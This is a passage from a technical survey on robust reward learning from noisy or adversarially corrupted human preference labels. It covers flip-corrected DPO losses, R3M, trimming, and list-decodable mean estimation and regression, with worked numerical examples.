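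Annotators also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to two nearly identical items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries, and in 35.7% of cases in PluriHarms, which covers harmful requests. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of annotator.

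The estimated error rate for a single dataset depends heavily on the method. On HH-RLHF, Bukharin and colleagues' robust method treated 1.2% of comparisons as outliers, far below the earlier estimates of 18.4% and 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on the full dataset contradicted 25% of its labels. The 25% figure probably overstates the errors. In the worked pair, honest judges choose the less preferred answer 18% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would contradict 18% of their labels.

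Reversing the contradicted labels still helped in *RLTHF*. The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Reversing the labels raised the model's score from 51.0 to 55.7 on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 on a dataset of summaries.

All of these error estimates are below one half, the range ordinary robust methods were designed for. Robustness still matters at these rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites a measurement in which flipping an additional 10% of the labels cut a model's win rate by 30%. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* cites a benchmark of simulated control tasks in which 10% wrong labels lowered performance by up to 20%.

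### Correcting for random flips

If every label flips with the same known probability ε, a developer can change the training loss so that the flips cancel on average. Let g be the predicted reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, and let ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) be the usual loss. The corrected loss is

ℓ̂(g) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term subtracts the contribution that flipped labels would make. Averaged over the flips, ℓ̂ equals the loss on the original labels, so the fit converges to the rewards that clean data would give.

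The denominator is also the method's weakness, because it shrinks to zero as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.375, the flip rate equivalent to three quarters of annotators guessing, the correction multiplies the loss by up to 4 and its variance by up to about 16. At ε = 0.45, these factors are about 10 and 100. At ε = 0.5, the loss is undefined and the labels are random, which makes them uninformative, as the previous section showed.

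Near that point, a small error in ε greatly changes the correction. If an audit puts the flip rate at 45% with a margin of 5 points, the right value of 1/(1 − 2ε) could be anywhere from 5 to infinity. The correction restores the sizes of the reward gaps but adds no information, so fitting the uncorrected labels may be safer when only the ranking matters.

*When Human Preferences Flip* compares this correction, known as rDPO when applied to DPO, with a more cautious one called cDPO. Ordinary DPO weights each comparison's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded choice. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight, and cDPO subtracts ε. The cDPO weight therefore falls to zero when p reaches 1 − ε, which prevents overconfidence but doesn't undo the bias.

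Both corrections assume a single flip rate for the whole dataset. The paper's method estimates a rate for each comparison from the answers' length, their predictability under the language model and the gap between the model's scores for them. This is more realistic for careless annotators, who may well make more mistakes on long answers. It is less suited to coordinated errors, because it first estimates which labels are flipped from the language model's early training on those same labels, and this estimate is wrong if most labels agree on the wrong answer.

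### Discounting comparisons that do not fit

R3M, Bukharin and colleagues' method, makes no assumption that errors are random. The penalty on its per-comparison offsets δ, introduced earlier, is an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to their total absolute size. Training alternates between the offsets and the reward model. With the reward model held fixed, the best offset for a comparison is

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0},

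where λ is the strength of the penalty. The reward model then takes an ordinary training step with the new offsets, at almost no extra computing cost.

This formula limits the push from any comparison to at most λ. The offset is zero if the model already gives the recorded choice a probability of at least 1 − λ. Otherwise, the offset raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ.

The ceiling helps when most labels are right, because the labels it limits most tend to be wrong. When most labels are corrupted, it hurts. In the worked pair, if the dishonest three quarters all choose b, plain fitting gives a gap of −1.36, while R3M with λ = 0.5 gives about −1.9, which is further from the true gap of 1.5. This happens because the model now disagrees mainly with the honest labels, so the ceiling limits those.

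Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots. They generated labels from each task's true reward, then corrupted them. In the harshest test, they reversed the comparisons with the largest true reward gaps. The table shows the trained robots' performance as a share of the performance achieved by training on the true reward.

| Labels reversed | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
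|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | Plain fitting | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 6.25% | R3M | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | Plain fitting | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 12.5% | R3M | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 25% | Plain fitting | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 25% | R3M | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine tests, although the spread between training runs was often larger than the difference between methods. At 25% corruption, both methods failed on all three robots. Errors in the clearest preference comparisons therefore cause failure well before half the data is corrupted.

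Results were better on language data because its existing errors are milder. Bukharin and colleagues added no corruption and measured how often an AI judge preferred the new model's answers to those of the starting model. Combining R3M with DPO raised this win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. A simpler approach trains once, discards pairs with a small learned reward difference, and trains again. It requires twice as much training and reached 62.6% on summaries, but only 55.1% on dialogue.

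Even when each label's influence is capped, a badly wrong label can still have the maximum influence allowed. Statisticians call a method *redescending* if a data point's influence falls back towards zero as the point becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that earlier alignment methods, including DPO, lack this property, and proposes a loss, Hölder-DPO, that has it. The new loss also helps identify mislabelled comparisons, because the trained model assigns them very low probability. But when honest labels are the minority, a model that has learned the majority's preferences assigns them equally low probability, and a redescending method would then ignore them almost completely.

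*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) ranks comparisons by how much damage a flipped label could do, rather than by how well the label fits. In a model with fixed features, flipping a label changes that comparison's gradient by an amount proportional to the length of the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the model's current weights. The developer can therefore rank the comparisons before training starts. Given an upper bound K on the number of flipped labels, one version of the method removes the K most influential comparisons, and another gives them less weight.

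The drawback is that the developer throws away K comparisons, most of which may be honest. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the training direction grows roughly in proportion to K/N, where N is the size of the dataset. In tests on three preference datasets, they found that outright removal helps most when the flips fall on influential comparisons. But an adversary who expects trimming can flip other labels instead. If K is a third of the dataset, those flips could make up half of what remains after trimming, which is enough to erase the signal on a repeated pair.

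### Trimming, confidence sets and cutting

Another group of methods comes with guarantees for an adversary who can alter the answers as well as the labels. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an adversary has changed up to a share ε of the pairs in a fixed dataset, and that the developer knows ε. Their procedure first removes comparisons with suspiciously extreme features. It then looks for the reward weights that best explain some subset containing 1 − ε of the data, alternating between two steps:

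1. Keep the 1 − ε of comparisons that the current weights make most probable.
2. Refit the weights to those comparisons.

When the data covers some kinds of output poorly, many reward functions remain plausible after this fit. Mandal and colleagues collect them in a confidence set and choose the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the set. This keeps the system from exploiting a reward estimate that happens to be too high.

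How well this works depends on the data's coverage of feature space. If the data covers every direction, the bound on the loss compared with ideal behaviour grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, it grows with √ε or, for one of the algorithms, ε^(1/4). These are much larger than ε when ε is small. For example, √0.01 is 0.1. The √ε bound also grows with the number of features. For a single decision with ten features, and taking all hidden constants as 1, it is uninformative unless ε is below about 4%. The method could do better than its bound in practice, but the guarantee is no help at ε = 0.25 or 0.75.

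Trimming has a more basic problem when the honest data is a minority. With ε = 0.75, the procedure keeps whichever quarter of the data best fits some reward function. Honest judges make mistakes, so answers from a dishonest group that is always consistent would fit better and be kept instead. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several interacting systems and explicitly require ε < 1/2. They also say they know of no robust likelihood methods for rewards outside the family of generalised linear models, which excludes the neural networks that developers train.

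Guarantees still depend on the amount of corruption when comparisons are collected during training instead of in advance. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives one comparison per round, while an adversary flips at most C labels over K rounds. The learner gives less weight to comparisons in directions it knows little about, where one false label could do the most harm. The bound on its total loss has one term that grows with √K and another proportional to C. Averaged over the rounds, the first term shrinks towards zero as K grows, but the second stays constant if C is a fixed share of K, so more rounds can't lower the bound on average loss below that constant.

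Xie and colleagues narrow down a set of possible reward functions. Each comparison splits the set into functions that agree with the label and functions that don't. If the method discarded every function that disagreed with a label, a single wrong label would eliminate the true function. It therefore collects comparisons in batches of N and keeps every function that agrees with at least (1 − γ)N of the labels in each batch. The true function stays in the set as long as no more than a share γ of each batch is wrong, and the developer doesn't need to identify the wrong labels. They tested the method on simulated cart-pole and walking tasks with 20% and 30% wrong labels.

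This stops at one half for linear rewards because whenever the true weights w disagree with a label, the opposite weights −w agree with it. Suppose at least half of the labels in every batch are wrong, and the developer sets γ high enough for w to survive. Then −w agrees with at least half of each batch, so it survives too, and the method can't distinguish the true ordering from its reverse. To tolerate 75% wrong labels, the developer would have to keep every function that agrees with at least a quarter of the batch, which rules out very little.

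### When to stay and when to move to lists

The decision depends on three results from the audit: the accuracy p of the recorded labels after correcting for the trusted judges' own mistakes, the margin of error on p, and whether the errors follow a pattern.

The developer can stay with plain fitting if the whole confidence interval for p lies above one half and errors look like guessing, with similar rates across topics and no group of annotators whose accuracy is well below half. Plain fitting then needs about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels as it would with clean data, which is 16 times at 62.5% accuracy and 100 times at 55%. If that is too expensive and a few annotators account for most of the guessing, testing annotators and removing those who fail may be cheaper.

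If errors follow a pattern but are few, methods such as R3M or trimming are worth using. The robot experiments suggest a rough working limit of 10% to 15% for errors on clear comparisons, though one of the three robots did badly even at 6%. At around 25%, a developer shouldn't rely on these methods without checking the result against trusted comparisons, even though the formal barrier is higher.

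A list of candidate reward functions is the better choice when the interval for p includes or falls below one half on a topic that matters, or when most annotators may share the same error. It is also better when one party could control most of the accounts, even if the audit looks good, because that party could answer ordinary questions honestly and lie only on the few it cares about. If only one topic fails, the developer can use lists for that topic and keep the ordinary reward model for the rest. Lists require either numerical scores with sufficiently varied features or comparisons grouped by annotator. A developer who has only anonymous single comparisons and can't rule out a hostile majority should spend the money on new labels.

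## How a short list of candidates is produced: estimating an average

The methods that list candidate reward functions grew out of a simpler task, estimating the average of the honest points when most of the data is corrupted. Each point is a list of d numbers, which could be one annotator's average feature difference between the answers they chose and the answers they rejected. Of the n points, αn are honest and come from a distribution with an unknown mean μ. The learner assumes only that the standard deviation of the honest points is at most σ in every direction.

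### Why a short list is enough

A vector is *plausible* if it is the average of some group of αn points with standard deviation at most σ in every direction. The average of the honest points is plausible, apart from sampling error. An adversary can make other vectors plausible too, but only a few of them can be far from one another, for the same reason as with numerical scores.

The proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality. In any given direction, at most a share σ²/t² of a group's points are outliers, meaning they lie further than t from the group's average. Setting t = σ√(10/α) makes this bound α/10. If two plausible vectors are more than 2t apart, every point projected onto the line through them is further than t from at least one of them. A point that belongs to both groups is therefore an outlier in at least one. Each group contains a share α of the data, so its outliers make up at most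 α²/10 of the data, and the two groups overlap in at most α²/5 of the data.

At α = 0.25, each plausible vector accounts for 25% of the data, and any two groups share at most 1.25%. Five such vectors form ten pairs, so their groups would cover at least

5 × 25% − 10 × 1.25% = 112.5%

of the data, which is impossible. At most four plausible vectors can be more than 2t, or about 12.6σ, apart. To make a list, a learner could keep adding plausible vectors that are at least that far from all the earlier ones until no more fit. The honest average is plausible, so it must lie within 12.6σ of some entry. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, prove a version that allows fractional weights on the points and gives a limit of 2/α entries for every α.

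A sample of honest points can be more spread out than the distribution it came from, but Charikar and colleagues bounded the increase by a constant factor. Given at least d honest points, at least half of them very likely have a spread of no more than 4.9σ around μ in every direction. The guarantees therefore require n to be at least about d/α, which is 400 points for 100 features when α is 1/4.

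The counting proof shows that a short list exists, but it isn't a practical way to find one because there are too many subsets to search. The number of ways to choose 2,500 points from 10,000 has more than 2,400 digits.

### Filtering and splitting

When most of the data is honest, a simple filter works. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, removes points that lie unusually far out along it, and repeats until the variance is low in every direction. The usual guarantee is that the filter removes at least as many corrupted points as honest ones. That isn't enough at α = 0.25, because a filter that removed one honest point for every corrupted one would remove every honest point and leave 5,000 corrupted ones. And if the data consists of four distant clusters, none of them is more of an outlier than the others.

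Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, solved this with a *multifilter*, which can split the data into overlapping groups as well as remove points. Their version assumed that the honest points follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard extended it to any distribution with limited spread. With distances measured so that σ = 1, and every point starting with a weight of 1, their algorithm works as follows:

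1. Find the direction in which the weighted points have the greatest variance.
2. On that line, mark the interval that leaves out a share α/8 of the weight at each end.
3. If the variance is below a threshold of order log²(1/α), stop and return the weighted average as a candidate.
4. If the variance is high only because of points far outside the interval, reduce each point's weight by a fraction proportional to its squared distance from the interval. The furthest point drops to zero.
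5. If the variance is high even near the interval, choose a cut on the line and form two groups. Each group contains everything on its own side of the cut plus a strip of width R on the other side.
6. Discard any group whose weight is below αn/2, and return to step 1 with each remaining group.

The strips keep most honest points together in one group even when the cut runs through the middle of them. The group on the same side of the cut as the honest points' average keeps every honest point within R of that average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share 2/R² of the honest weight lies further out (the 2 allows for earlier reweighting). The algorithm accepts a split only if each group leaves out at least 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of the total weight, which is 144/R² at α = 0.25. The share of honest weight that this group loses is therefore at most 1/72 of the share of all weight it loses. Step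 4 obeys the same limit. By following this group after each split, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that at least one final group keeps three quarters of the honest weight.

If that group has low variance, its average is a good candidate. Suppose honest points make up a share β of the group's weight, and their average is a distance g from the group's average. These points alone contribute at least βg² to the variance along the line between the two averages, so g can't be large if the variance is small. Since β is at least 3α/4, the error is at most of order σ log(1/α)/√α.

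### An example with four clusters

Suppose there are 10,000 points with two features, and the 2,500 honest ones lie around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary places 2,500 points around (0, 60), 2,475 around (100, 0) and 2,475 around (100, 60), all with the same spread as the honest points. The last 50 points sit exactly at (1000, 30). Diakonikolas and colleagues don't specify the constant in the variance threshold, so this example uses a threshold of 100.

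In the first round, the variance is about 7,000 along the first feature and 900 along the second. The marked interval on the first feature runs from about −1.5 to 101.6. Even without the 50 distant points, the variance is about 2,500, so the algorithm splits the data. A cut at 50 with R = 20 puts everything below 70 in one group and everything above 30 in the other. Each group leaves out half of the data, more than the required 36% (144/400).

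The left group now varies mostly along the second feature. A cut at 30, again with R = 20, separates the honest cluster from the fake one at (0, 60). In the right group, the 50 distant points raise the variance along the first feature from about 1 to about 8,000, so the algorithm reduces weights instead of splitting. The distant points' weights drop to zero, and the other points lose less than a thousandth of a percent of theirs. A cut at 30 on the second feature then separates the two remaining clusters.

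All four groups now have a variance of about 1, so the algorithm returns four averages, each accurate to about 0.02 per feature. It cannot determine which average comes from the honest group. If all four groups were sincere annotators with different tastes, the list would describe all four, and a developer could use it to study any of them.

The result is less precise when the clusters are close together. If they were at the corners of a square with sides of 10, the greatest variance would be about 26, below the threshold, so the algorithm would return a single candidate at the centre of the square, 7.1 away from every cluster's average. This still satisfies the guarantee, which only requires a candidate within a certain multiple of σ.

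### Pruning the list

On less tidy data, the algorithm can return many candidates, some of them nearly identical because the groups overlap. To limit their number, it accepts a split only if the squared weights of the two new groups add up to no more than the squared weight of the original group. The squared weights of all the final groups then add up to at most n². Each group weighs at least αn/2, so there are at most 4/α² groups, which is 64 when α = 0.25.

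To remove near-duplicates, the algorithm goes through the candidates in any order and keeps each one only if it is further than a set distance from every candidate already kept. This distance is of order σ log(1/α)/√α, the same order as the error. If the algorithm drops the best candidate, it must already have kept another within that distance, so pruning increases the error by at most a constant factor. Each remaining candidate has its own low-variance group containing at least an α/2 fraction of the data. The counting proof therefore applies, and the final list has on the order of 1/α entries.

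### The convex-optimisation method

The first efficient algorithm for this problem, by Charikar and colleagues, works differently. It gives every data point xᵢ its own estimate wᵢ and requires all the estimates to lie inside one ellipse, described by a matrix Y. It then chooses the estimates and the ellipse to minimise

Σ cᵢ‖wᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ tr(Y),

where cᵢ is the weight of point i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and tr(Y) is the sum of the squared half-axes of the ellipse. The first term pulls each estimate towards its own point, and the second keeps the ellipse small. Corrupted points can influence the honest points' estimates only by changing the ellipse.

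A single extreme point could still stretch the ellipse a long way. To find such points, the algorithm tries to replace each point's estimate with an average of the estimates of at least αn/2 points. The average usually fits an honest point almost as well as its own estimate, because many other points are like it. If the point is an outlier, the average fits much worse, and the algorithm reduces the point's weight accordingly. Charikar and colleagues prove that, proportionally, honest points lose weight at most half as fast as the whole dataset, so at least half of the honest weight remains when the ellipse is small enough for the algorithm to stop. The algorithm then groups the estimates into clusters and runs again on each cluster, which gives tighter estimates each time.

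The final list has at most 1/((1 − s)α) entries, where s is a number up to 1/2 that the developer chooses. The error is of order

σ√(log(2/α)/(αs)).

At α = 0.25, any s below 0.2 gives at most four entries. Raising s to 0.5 allows up to eight but reduces the error. If we ignore the logarithm and constants, the error is σ/√α, which is 2σ at α = 0.25 and 10σ at α = 0.01.

The same method can use any convex loss in place of squared distance, including the logistic loss used to fit Bradley-Terry reward models. But Charikar and colleagues point out that their guarantee is essentially vacuous for linear classification. It allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, while a model with all weights set to zero has a loss of only ln 2, or about 0.69. Learning from comparisons therefore requires more than changing the loss function.

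### Faster algorithms

Charikar and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time, but it is too slow for data with many features because it repeatedly solves a large semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices). The multifilter avoids this, and its slowest step in each round is finding the direction of greatest variance, which takes about as long as reading the data a few times. But in the worst case, each round removes only one point, so the number of rounds can grow with n.

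*List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020) removed the extra factor of n by using faster methods for semidefinite programs, but its running time rises steeply as α falls. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) then reduced this dependence on α with an algorithm called SIFT. While earlier methods look for clusters as they go, SIFT first looks for a small subspace, with about 1/α dimensions, that contains most of the difference between the honest average and the overall average. To find it, SIFT examines the roughly 1/α directions of greatest variance together and reduces the weights of outliers until the variance outside those directions is low. It then finds all the clusters at once inside the subspace, where simple methods are fast enough.

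The slowest step became finding so many directions at once. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) replaced this step with a faster multifilter that needs only one-dimensional projections. The table gives the running times without constants and logarithmic factors. The last column applies each formula to 10,000 points with 100 features at α = 0.25.

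| Method | Running time | Error, in units of σ | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | polynomial | √(log(1/α)/α) | not stated |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard | n²d/α² | log(1/α)/√α | 160 billion |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | nd/α^C, with C at least 6 | 1/√α | at least 4 billion |
| *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* | nd/α + 1/α⁶ | 1/√α | 4 million |
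| *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time* | n^(1+c)d, for any fixed c > 0 | log(1/α)/√α | 2.5 million at c = 0.1 |

Just reading this dataset takes a million operations, so the fastest methods are close to the minimum. These are worst-case bounds, not measured times, and the hidden constants could change the ranking at this size. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard expect their multifilter to need far fewer than n rounds on reasonable data, because similar filters for data with an honest majority do. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle to using lists of averages than computing time is.

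### The limit on accuracy

A learner can make the error small by reducing the corrupted share if most of the data is honest. If only a minority is honest, some error remains no matter how much data there is, because the adversary can fill the dataset with many slightly different groups, each of which could be the honest one.

For example, suppose each of the d features is a yes/no item that applies to a quarter of the points, independently of the other items. The honest points could be exactly those with any one of the items. These d possible groups have the same limited spread but different averages. If the features are scaled so that σ = 1, any two of the averages are about 2.4 apart, so no candidate can be within 1.2 of both. A list that guarantees an error below 1.2σ therefore needs at least d entries. If the items are rarer and α is smaller, the same example gives a limit of order σ/√α.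 The algorithms in the table with errors of that order are therefore as accurate as possible, up to constants, for a list whose length doesn't depend on d.

To do better, the learner must assume more about the honest points. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, very few of them lie far from μ, and a group selected by a single feature no longer looks honest. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that the best possible error is then of order √log(1/α), for any list whose length is polynomial in 1/α. Ignoring constants, the error falls only from 2 to 1.2 at α = 0.25, but from 10 to 2.1 at α = 0.01.

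This accuracy requires more data and computing time. The algorithm can't tell from variance alone whether points follow a normal distribution, so it must also check higher moments, such as averages of fourth powers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart's algorithm uses polynomials of a chosen degree k. Its error is of order α^(−1/(2k)), up to factors that depend on k and logarithms, and its running time is about (d/α)^(Ck) for a constant C. At α = 0.01, going from k = 1 to k = 2 reduces α^(−1/(2k)) from 10 to 3.2. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering*, reached the optimal error of √log(1/α), but the exponent in the running time grows with log(1/α). The 2017 paper gives evidence that statistical query algorithms can't avoid requirements of this kind.

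The limit of √log(1/α) comes from another way of hiding groups. The adversary makes half of the data follow a normal distribution centred at zero. An honest group centred a short distance from zero in some direction would make up only a share α of the data, so its density curve would lie almost entirely below that of the central half. Only a thin part of its tail would rise above that curve, and the adversary can cover that part by adding a tiny number of points. The data then looks exactly as it would if the honest group were there. Because each such group needs so few added points, the adversary can do this in a huge number of directions at once.

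If the groups are centred 2ε from zero, the number of directions is at least exp(c log²(1/α)/ε²) for some constant c. A list that guarantees error ε needs a separate entry for each direction. In this construction, with α = 0.25, an error of 0.5 requires at least 10 entries, an error of 0.1 about 100,000, and an error of 0.01 more than 10^260. The data needs enough features to fit all these directions, but since the directions only have to be more than 60 degrees apart, a few thousand features are enough even for an error of 0.01. Large language models have internal representations of that size.

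### Longer lists for higher accuracy

If the list may be longer than a polynomial in 1/α, any accuracy is possible. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that for normally distributed honest points the adversary can't do much better than the construction above. A list of size

exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

always suffices for error ε, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. The length doesn't depend on the number of features. Before this result, it was not known whether any such list existed for errors well below 1. The earlier yes/no example shows that limited spread alone would not be enough, since there the length of an accurate list grows with d.

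The proof refines the counting argument. Suppose there are l candidates, all at least ε apart, and each has enough data points around it for those points to be the honest group. Divide the space into regions, each containing the points nearest to one candidate. Let qᵢ be the share of candidate i's own normal distribution that falls in its region. At least a share αqᵢ of the data must then lie in that region. The regions don't overlap, so these shares add up to at most 1, and the sum of the qᵢ is at most 1/α. When the candidates are far apart, every qᵢ is close to 1, so there can be at most about 1/α candidates. When they are close together, each qᵢ may be tiny, and the proof must show that the sum still exceeds 1/α if l is large.

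Chen and colleagues compare each qᵢ with another probability, pᵢ, which is the chance that candidate i has the largest inner product with a random vector drawn from a normal distribution centred at zero. Exactly one candidate has the largest inner product on each draw, so the pᵢ add up to 1. Once region i is shifted so that its candidate sits at zero, it contains every vector for which candidate i has the largest inner product, plus a margin of ε/2 around them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, adding such a margin to a set with small probability p multiplies that probability by at least about exp(cε√log(1/p)), where c is a constant, and this factor grows as p shrinks.

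If all l candidates are equally likely to win, then pᵢ = 1/l and the sum of the qᵢ is at least exp(cε√log l). This sum can't exceed 1/α, so log l is at most of order log²(1/α)/ε², as claimed. For example, at α = 0.25 and ε = 1, the margin is 0.5 and the sum can't exceed 4. A margin of 0.5 multiplies a probability of 1/288 by at least 4, so there can be at most about 288 equally likely candidates.

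The argument would fail if a few candidates won almost every draw, because the margin adds relatively little to the probability of a set that is already likely. Chen and colleagues rule this out with Sudakov's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the average size of the largest inner product when many candidates are well separated. If only a few candidates usually won, the average would fall below that bound.

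This proof assumes unlimited data and computing time. For real samples, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that first runs the 2022 filter to get a short, rough list, then works separately around each entry. It uses high-degree polynomials to remove outliers and find a subspace that nearly contains μ. The subspace's dimension doesn't depend on d. The algorithm then tries every point on a fine grid in the subspace, and keeps a point if some weighted share α of the data has nearly the same moments around it as a normal distribution has around its mean. Finally, it removes near-duplicates, which leaves a limited number of candidates by a version of the counting argument.

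With L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)) for the length of the list, the number of samples required is at least

d^(C log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(L),

where C is a constant. The running time is

d^(C log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/ε²))),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For fixed α and ε, both are polynomial in d, and Chen and colleagues present the algorithm as efficient in that sense. But L is itself an exponential, so the second term is doubly exponential in both formulas. Setting all the hidden constants to 1, with α = 0.25 and 100 features, ε = 1 gives about 7,000 for the first term and 900 for the second. At ε = 0.5, the first term is about 10^15 and the second about 10^947. The result therefore settles how long an accurate list must be, but doesn't provide a usable way to compute one.

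A developer can reduce the error much more easily by making each point more precise, since all the errors scale with σ. If a point is the average of 100 independent answers from one annotator, its random noise is a tenth of a single answer's. Averaging doesn't remove real differences between honest annotators, and it requires a dataset that records who gave each answer.

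## Candidate reward functions from numerical scores

When annotators give outputs numerical scores, a learner can list whole reward functions instead of averages. In this setting, called list-decodable linear regression, each data point is an output with d features x and a score y. For the honest share α of the points,

y = w·x + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation σ. The other points can have any features and any scores. The examples below assume that honest features follow a standard normal distribution and that w has length 1, so honest rewards have a standard deviation of 1. An error of 1 is then no better than setting every weight to zero, and σ measures the scoring error relative to the real differences between outputs.

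### How accurate a short list can be

The counting argument described earlier, from the 2021 regression paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, shows what is possible with unlimited computing time. Ignoring constants, at α = 0.25 with 100 features, it needs d/α³ = 6,400 scores and gives a list of fewer than 16 candidates. At least one has an error of at most order (σ/α)√log(1/α), which is 4.7σ.

This error is larger than σ/√α, the error for estimating averages, because a wrong reward function fits some honest scores by chance. If its weights are a distance g from w, its predictions are within σ of the true rewards on a share of about σ/g of the outputs. Two candidates need largely separate groups of supporting points only when that share is below about α, that is, when g is at least about σ/α.

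No list of polynomial length can do much better. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the error is at least of order (σ/α)/√log(1/α), or 3.4σ at α = 0.25, when d is large. They constructed a dataset that contains a plausible honest group for each of many candidate weight vectors, which point in nearly perpendicular directions and outnumber the entries in the list. Such a dataset can exist because random scores alone nearly provide a plausible honest group for every candidate. If someone scores at random over a range of width σ/α, and the true rewards lie within that range, roughly a fraction α of the scores will be within σ of the true reward, whichever candidate is the true one.

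This is a serious limit for human ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people rate nearly identical items inconsistently. If the differences follow a normal distribution, this inconsistency corresponds to a scoring error of about 8 points out of 100 in PRISM and 12 in PluriHarms. At α = 0.25, an error of σ/α is then 33 or 46 points, which is larger than the 29-point standard deviation of scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Ignoring constant factors, single scores this noisy are of little use at that α, even with unlimited computing time.

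### The sum-of-squares method

Karmalkar and colleagues (2019) and Raghavendra and Yau (*List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, 2019) independently found the first algorithms for this problem that run in polynomial time when α is fixed. Both algorithms use sum-of-squares programming, a general technique for handling systems of polynomial equations.

In the simplest case, honest scores contain no error. A group of αn points is *soluble* if a single weight vector fits all of its scores. The honest group is soluble, but an adversary can create so many other soluble groups that a list of all their weight vectors would be exponentially long in d. Karmalkar and colleagues instead look for a probability distribution over soluble groups that uses all the data points as evenly as possible. A group drawn from the most even distribution contains, on average, at least a share α of the honest points.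 If it contained fewer, shifting some probability to the honest group would make the distribution more even.

With 10,000 scores and α = 0.25, each group has 2,500 points, and at least 625 of them are honest on average, so at least one draw in eight must contain more than 300 honest points. With 100 normally distributed features, only the true w fits that many honest scores exactly, so w is the weight vector for that group. A list made from 35 draws will miss w less than 1% of the time.

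Searching over all distributions on groups would take far too long, so the algorithm solves a looser version of the problem:

1. Write the requirements as polynomial equations. Each point has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the group includes the point and 0 if not. The equation sᵢ² = sᵢ allows only those two values, Σsᵢ = αn fixes the size of the group, and sᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ) = 0 makes w fit every included point.
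2. Compute a table of averages in place of a distribution. The table gives an average for every product of up to k variables. It must respect the equations and give every squared polynomial of degree up to k a non-negative average. A semidefinite program finds the most even table in time n^O(k). There may be no real distribution with these averages, but any fact with a short proof based on squares being non-negative still holds for them.
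3. Turn the table into candidates. Dividing the average of sᵢw by the average of sᵢ gives the typical weight vector for groups that include point i. Karmalkar and colleagues call this the point's vote. Most honest votes are close to w, so the algorithm picks on the order of 1/α points at random, favouring those with a high average sᵢ, and returns their votes.

Raghavendra and Yau solve a similar program but extract candidates differently. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a data point, assumes either that the point is in the honest group or that it isn't, and updates the table. It favours points that are most informative about w, and after on the order of 1/α⁴ rounds the table is concentrated around one candidate. Each run at least halves the error with probability of order α, so the algorithm needs many runs.

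These methods are polynomial only in a technical sense. For an error of 1/4, Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm needs (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) scores and (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) time. At α = 0.25, the exponents are of order 256 and 65,536. With 100 features and every hidden constant set to 1, that is about 10^666 scores and 10^170,000 operations. Halving the target error multiplies the first exponent by 16 and the second by 256.

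Raghavendra and Yau's method needs d^O(1/α⁴) scores, and its error is of order σ/α^1.5, which is 8σ at α = 0.25. Its list has on the order of (1/σ)^log(1/α) candidates. They describe the list as constant-sized for α = 1/4 and σ = 10⁻⁷, and its length doesn't depend on d, but with natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 5 billion candidates.

### Why honest features must vary in every direction

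The argument above works only if the honest features are *anti-concentrated*, meaning that x·v is rarely close to zero for any direction v. When x·v = 0, the weight vectors w and w + v give the output the same score. If a feature such as "cites a source" is zero in 80% of honest outputs, the scores for those outputs provide no information about that feature's weight.

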